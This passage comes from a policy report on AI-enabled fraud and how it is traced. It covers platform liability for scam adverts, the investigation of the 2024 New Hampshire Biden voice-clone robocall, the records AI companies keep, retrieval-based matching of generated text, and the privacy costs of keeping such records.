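Singapore has since given the police stronger powers over the transfers that the framework doesn't cover. A law passed in September 2026 lets them order banks and phone companies to share information and disable accounts linked to scams. Members of Parliament worried that innocent people could have their accounts suspended, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026).

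Australia's reported scam losses are only a starting point, because most of the duties do not yet apply. People reported losing at least A$2.03 billion in 2024. The Adviser's *Scams prevention starts outside the perimeter* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at A$2.18 billion, about 7% higher. Reported losses may rise further once the duties apply, even if actual losses fall, because victims who can get A$2,000 back automatically have a much better reason to report a scam.

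### The case for starting with platforms

In March 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *Deepfake Financial Fraud*, Schiffrin and Marwick's survey of how governments regulate deepfake scams. They argue that responsibility should move from individuals to institutions, and recommend measures including verifying advertisers' identities, creating searchable databases of advertisements and those who pay for them, and labelling all synthetic media. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How to Regulate Deepfake Financial Fraud*, they also stressed cooperation between countries and said that platforms were the best place to start.

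Of these measures, only labelling depends on whether AI was used. Marwick accepts that criminals will evade the labels but thinks some labels are better than none. The labelling experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this, because labelling some images can make false claims that use unlabelled images more believable.

Verifying advertisers avoids this problem. Marwick mentions a successful scam advertisement that offered a full rack of McCormick spices for $20 and needed no deepfake. A platform that checked who was paying for advertisements could stop that one in the same way as one with a fake Elon Musk.

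The argument for making platforms responsible comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in 1970 that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a fake investment advertisement reaches a million people and 50 of them send money. The platform has to check one advertiser, while banks have to pick out 50 payments among a great many honest ones, and public education has to reach all million people. This argument applies only to scams that begin on a platform. If someone phones a grandmother using her grandson's cloned voice, there is no advertiser to check, and her bank or phone company may be able to stop the scam at the lowest cost.

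Platforms object that they handle too many advertisements to check them all. In The Point's *Why Meta should shoulder the burden of stopping deep fake adverts* (2026), Schiffrin and the economist Joseph Stiglitz reply that profits grow with volume, so even large spending on prevention would reduce them only slightly. They cite a Reuters finding that Meta shows more than 15 billion "high risk" advertisements a day and earns over $7 billion a year from them. This shows that Meta can afford checks, but not that the checks would work. Fraudsters can pass identity checks with stolen or AI-made documents, as they do to open bank accounts, or take over an honest advertiser's account. Still, checking advertisers is easier than checking every advertisement, because there are fewer of them and the platform already takes payment from each. The volume objection is much stronger for private messages and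 ordinary posts.

The technology industry group CCIA Europe complained instead that the EU rules side with "Big Banks and Telcos" and make it easier for fraudsters to exploit consumers, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. Under the agreed text, banks can pass the cost to a platform only if it left the content up after a warning, and they have to repay the customer first. If banks could always pass on the cost, they would have less reason to stop payments.

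Phone companies can argue that they only carry messages and should not judge what people say. Singapore's list is partly consistent with this, since companies can check a sender's name or scan for a malicious link without judging whether a message is true. A phone call has no link to scan, and listening to every conversation for signs of fraud would seriously invade privacy. Many countries instead require identification to buy a SIM card, but Schiffrin told Hendrix that she was not sure this worked, and it worries advocates of free expression. A narrower duty would be to record where each call entered the network, which investigators need to know to trace the call, whether the voice was real or cloned.

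## Records kept by AI companies and the tracing of the New Hampshire robocall

Investigators used phone records in one of the best-documented cases of a cloned voice. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged them to save their vote for the November election. The call didn't ask for money, but investigators had to answer the same questions as in a fraud case: whether AI made the voice, which system made it, and who was responsible.

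### Tracing the calls

The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with them. Confused voters called the number back, and the former chair reported the robocalls to the state attorney general the next morning, according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of phone companies.

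A false caller ID number misleads the person who answers, but it doesn't change the phone companies' records. A call usually passes through several companies, and each one records which company handed it the call. In a traceback, investigators start with the recipient's phone company and follow these records back, one company at a time, to where the call entered the network. The Industry Traceback Group does this in the US.

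The tracebacks led to Lingo Telecom, which had put 3,978 of the 9,581 calls onto the network, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024). Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. According to the notice, Life said in a subpoena reply dated February 7, 17 days after the calls, that a sister company, Voice Broadcasting, had used its equipment to send them for a client, the political consultant Steve Kramer.

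Life's files also contained Kramer's instructions. He had emailed the company a list of voters, the recording and the times to call, and told it which false number to display. According to the man who made the recording, Kramer believed that nobody could trace a call with a false number. The same evidence would have led to Kramer if he had hired a human mimic instead of using AI.

### Identifying the voice and its maker

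Pindrop, a company that sells protection against voice fraud, analysed the recording within four days. According to *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024), the company removed silence and noise, split the 39-second clip into 155 quarter-second pieces, and compared the traces in them with those left by 122 speech generators. It found a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components" (TTS, or text-to-speech, software reads typed words aloud).

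That qualification matters for tool attribution because a rival might use similar components, and a comparison with 122 known systems can't identify a system outside that collection. The 99% is also Pindrop's figure for its own product.

When Bloomberg's reporters submitted the call as voters heard it, ElevenLabs' public detector gave a 2% chance that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. It gave 84% for the version Pindrop had cleaned, according to Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*. An investigator who had tested only the original recording might have dropped ElevenLabs from the inquiry.

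ElevenLabs could probably have confirmed whether its software made the voice. A person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the company had traced the recording to a user and suspended the account by January 27. Users had to pay by credit card to clone a voice, but it is unclear whether ElevenLabs gave the card details to the authorities, and the company would not comment. On February 6, the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office said in *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) that it could not yet confirm that ElevenLabs' software had made the voice. The FCC's final order cites Pindrop and NBC News on this point, not the company's records.

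On February 23, Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, came forward and told NBC News that he had made the recording for Kramer. Vermont Public's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024) reports that he had screenshots of their messages and a record of a $150 payment from an account in the name of Kramer's father. Emails that the FCC later obtained from Kramer show that he sent the script at 8:57 one morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer admitted his part three days after Carpenter came forward. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer had planned to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary.

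| What investigators needed to know | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Where the calls entered the network | Phone companies' records | By January 31 |
| Who ordered the calls | Records of the calling companies | February 7 |
| Whether AI made the voice | Audio analysis, then the maker's own account | January 25 and February 23 |
| Which system made it | The same, and reportedly ElevenLabs' records | January 25 to February 23 |
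| Who operated the system | The maker, supported by messages and a payment | February 23 |

Records from ElevenLabs would have led first to Carpenter, who said he thought Kramer worked for Biden's campaign. An AI company's customer may not be the person responsible for the deception, in which case investigators need other evidence, such as emails or payments, to link the customer to that person.

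### How the cases ended

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. It checked 3,000 of the calls, set a fine of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because of how serious the conduct was. It found that he intended to defraud voters of their votes, but the use of AI was not an element of the offence. Inside Global Tech (2024) points out that the agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the robocall law, although it had ruled in February that the law's limits on artificial voices cover AI-generated ones.

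Lingo had given the highest of three trust ratings to about 2,000 calls that used the false number. This rating is supposed to mean that the phone company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's link to the number. Lingo paid $1 million to settle and, according to Telecompetitor, agreed to check each customer's identity and business against independent records.

Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, that Biden was not a declared candidate, and that the message never gave his name. Kramer admitted that the recording was made with AI, and proof of AI use did not help the prosecution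 on the points in dispute.

The League of Women Voters and three voters won a civil case against Kramer, partly because he never appeared and the court treated their claims as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that his acquittal did not prevent this, because civil claims need less proof and these arose under different laws. One claim concerned calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and since the message was plainly a recording, that claim didn't require proof of AI use either. In November 2025 the court awarded each of the three voters $7,500 and barred Kramer from similar conduct nationwide.

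Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided that a company that refuses to pay an FCC fine is entitled to a jury trial before the government can collect it (Coats, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect*). If the same applies to individuals, as seems likely, the government would have to prove its case to a second jury before it could collect Kramer's fine.

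### Why a fraud would be harder to trace

Kramer was an American who used American companies and emailed his instructions to the company that sent the calls. His 9,581 calls were easy to find, and two call-blocking services, YouMail and Nomorobo, helped to identify them. But a fraudster who telephones one grandmother may leave no recording, and police may not ask for a traceback over a single loss.

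If the call comes from abroad, investigators can use American records to trace it to the company that brought it into the country. To go further, they need help from a foreign phone company. A WhatsApp call doesn't pass through the same chain of companies, so only the app's owner would have useful records. AI companies' records are potentially more valuable in such cases, because a fraudster in Cambodia may be using an American chatbot or voice cloner.

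### What AI companies keep

A commercial AI service can have several kinds of record about a customer:

- account details, such as an email address, a phone number and the internet addresses used to log in
- payment details
- prompts and uploads, including the sample of a voice that the customer wants to clone
- the text, sound or pictures that the system produced

These records can show how much of a message came from AI, which no detector can do. If a victim received an email asking for urgent payment, the log would show whether the user asked the chatbot to invent the story, correct a draft or translate a finished message. The prompts might also show that the user knew the story was false.

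How long AI companies keep records depends on the company and the customer. In 2025, OpenAI normally erased ChatGPT conversations within 30 days after a user deleted them. To check for abuse, it also kept for up to 30 days data from software that connected directly to its models, but some business customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Anthropic could keep conversations that its safety systems had flagged for up to two years.

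Thirty days is short compared with the time a fraud takes to come to light. British victims of investment scams whom Refundee represented took an average of 18 months to report them. If the fraudster deleted the conversation at once, the company's copy would usually be gone long before the victim complained. US police can ask an online service to preserve records while they seek a warrant, but this works only if they know which service to ask and ask before the records are deleted.

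### Matching a message with stored output

The idea of searching an AI company's past output comes from *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023). The company stores everything its model writes. When somebody submits a sample, software finds the most similar stored text and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which it always does for an unaltered copy.

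The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts matched by mistake. They had language models write answers of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had another program reword them heavily. The better of their two methods, searching a store of 3,000 texts, still matched 96% to 98% of the reworded answers. They also tested a watermark in two of the models, and after the same rewording it could be detected in only 51% to 56% of the texts.

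The success rate fell as the store grew. In a larger test, increasing the store from 1 million to 15 million texts lowered the rate from 98.3% to 97.3% for one kind of text and from 90.0% to 80.4% for another. Even 15 million texts is less than nine minutes' worth of ChatGPT prompts at the rate OpenAI reported in 2025, about 2.5 billion a day.

Short messages are the main difficulty. With samples of 20 tokens, roughly 15 words, the method matched under 25% of reworded texts. The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. The cloned Biden voice read about 100 words of the script, including "malarkey", so a provider could probably have found it easily. A text such as "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone, this is my new number" has 11 words, and thousands of people may have typed something similar.

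The expected number of false matches in a search is *N* × *q*, where *N* is the number of stored texts searched and *q* is the chance that an unrelated text resembles the fraudulent message closely enough to match. Suppose a service produces 1 billion texts a day and *q* is one in a billion. A search of 30 days of output would give about 30 false matches. If the investigator knows that the fraudster wrote the message on one of two days, searching only those days would give about two. But if the message is so common that *q* is one in a million, even the two-day search would give about 2,000.

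A false match is more serious here than with an ordinary detector, because it points to a particular customer. If police submitted 1,000 scam messages written without AI, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly link about ten of them to somebody's account. Investigators should therefore use a match as a lead and check it against other evidence, such as the time of the message or the country of the login.

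Repeated rewording can also defeat the method. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a finding that five rounds of rewording can cut its accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that so much rewording may have changed the meaning, which would also make the text less useful to the fraudster. Scam workers who paste a chatbot's translation straight into a messaging app would be much easier to find.

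If the voice was generated from typed text, an investigator could transcribe the call and search the scripts that the provider's customers had entered. This avoids the problem that defeated ElevenLabs' detector, because a bad phone line doesn't change the words. If the fraudster instead used software that changed his voice as he spoke, there would be no script to search, so the provider would need to have kept the audio or a digital fingerprint of it. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) explains that a fingerprint, unlike a watermark, is made without inserting anything in the original.

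*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding a code for the user's identity in each AI-made image. Investigators would not have to search through everyone's output, but they would still need lawful access to a platform's records to find out whose code it was.

Investigators can also search a company's records starting from a prompt. In October 2025, Forbes reported that US investigators had obtained a warrant for OpenAI's records on a user who had told an undercover agent the wording of two of his ChatGPT prompts. The case concerned child abuse, not fraud.

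### What the companies report about fraud

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on customers who have misused their systems. The fraud cases mostly involve text. OpenAI's February 2025 report describes accounts that translated and wrote messages for a romance-baiting scheme. After OpenAI shared its findings, Meta said the activity appeared to come from a new scam compound in Cambodia. OpenAI's June report describes a scheme, also probably run from Cambodia, that offered people high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts and then asked them for money. Its October report covers scam operations apparently based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

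Anthropic reported in 2025 that a fraudster had posed as a recruiter to deceive job seekers in Eastern Europe and used Claude to make the messages sound like a native speaker's. In August the company described a bot on the messaging app Telegram that helped romance scammers write replies. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude for its emotional intelligence.

In these cases the companies closed the accounts they had found and sometimes passed information to other companies. Closing an account doesn't identify the person behind it, who can open another. The reports give few details of how the companies found the accounts, which is understandable because fraudsters could use those details to avoid detection.

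The inquiries behind these reports usually begin when a company notices suspicious use and tries to work out what the customer is doing, whereas the police start with a victim and need to find the account. The company may know that a customer wrote 500 scam messages without knowing who received them or whether anyone paid.

The reports are good evidence that organised fraudsters use commercial chatbots. They can't show how common this is, because the companies choose which cases to publish and can describe only what they notice. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. The true ratio could be quite different, since a scammer's request for a polite translation is harder to count than the question "is this a scam?"

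### Which laws require records

The EU AI Act's logging duty, which has not yet taken effect, probably wouldn't help in most frauds. It will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate, and companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. "High-risk" mainly means systems used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring or granting credit, or built into regulated products. Ordinary chatbots and voice cloners aren't included. The duty will apply to software that assesses a loan application, but not to the program that forged the applicant's photo. Even for high-risk systems, the Act requires logs that help to trace how the system worked, which need not include a copy of everything it produced.

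China has gone furthest in requiring AI companies to keep records. Since January 2023, providers of services that generate or alter voices, faces and other content have had to verify their users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity card, and keep logs. Under the 2025 labelling measures, a provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request must also record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Chinese police can use these records, but foreign police would need China's help to get them.

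The United States has no general federal law that requires AI companies to keep logs or check their customers' identities. Phone companies have had such duties for years, and the FCC's case against Lingo was based on poor customer checks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers. Those checks could help trace a fraudster who ran an open-weight model on a rented server, but not one who ran it at home. Consumer Reports has suggested that voice-cloning companies collect customers' credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio. Some fraudsters would use stolen cards, but investigators could use those as leads too.

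### Where there is nothing to search

No company stores the output of an open-weight model running on a fraudster's own computer. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that this makes matching against stored copies impossible, although a developer could build a watermark into the model before releasing it.

Resellers create a similar gap. When a company builds a product on another company's model, the model provider may not be able to see the product's users. The Telegram bot could have served 10,000 users through a few Anthropic accounts. If the reseller has also arranged for the provider to keep no data, only the reseller can connect a message with a person, and a reseller that serves scammers has good reason not to keep records.

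Foreign AI services may have complete logs that investigators can't get in time. A formal request from one country's police to another's often takes months, so a log kept for 30 days would be deleted before the company received the request.

### The cost of keeping everyone's conversations

Keeping records longer would help with late complaints, but nearly all the people whose conversations were kept would be honest. If a chatbot had 100 million users and 10,000 of them were fraudsters, the company would be keeping the conversations of 9,999 other people for each fraudster, including questions about their health, marriages and legal problems. EU data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, which would make this difficult to defend.

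A copyright case showed how a court could make an AI company keep its records. On May 13, 2025, a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order overrode users' own deletions. It covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, but not business customers whose data OpenAI had agreed not to keep. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to save new conversations ended on September 26.

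For more than four months, OpenAI kept roughly the archive that a fraud investigator would want, though for a purpose unrelated to fraud. In November the same judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. People who worry about keeping records for fraud investigations can reasonably expect other litigants to ask for them too.

The order also left out business customers. If a fraud rule did the same, a careful fraudster could avoid it by setting up a company and becoming a business customer, while ordinary people's deleted conversations stayed on file.

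AI companies could keep less data by storing a short code computed from each output instead of the text, then checking whether a victim's message gives the same code. They couldn't read conversations from the codes, though they could still test guesses at short, common messages. This method would miss reworded messages, because changing one word changes an ordinary code completely. Companies could instead keep only conversations that safety systems flag, as Anthropic does for up to two years, but a request to translate a friendly message may not look suspicious enough to flag.

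The case for a duty to keep records is strongest for voice cloning. A provider could keep the customer's payment details, the uploaded voice sample and the scripts for two years without storing anybody's general conversations. The provider would have to protect the samples well, since a thief could use them to clone the same voices. But far fewer people clone voices than use chatbots, and investigators could search the records when a victim came forward 18 months later with a saved voicemail.
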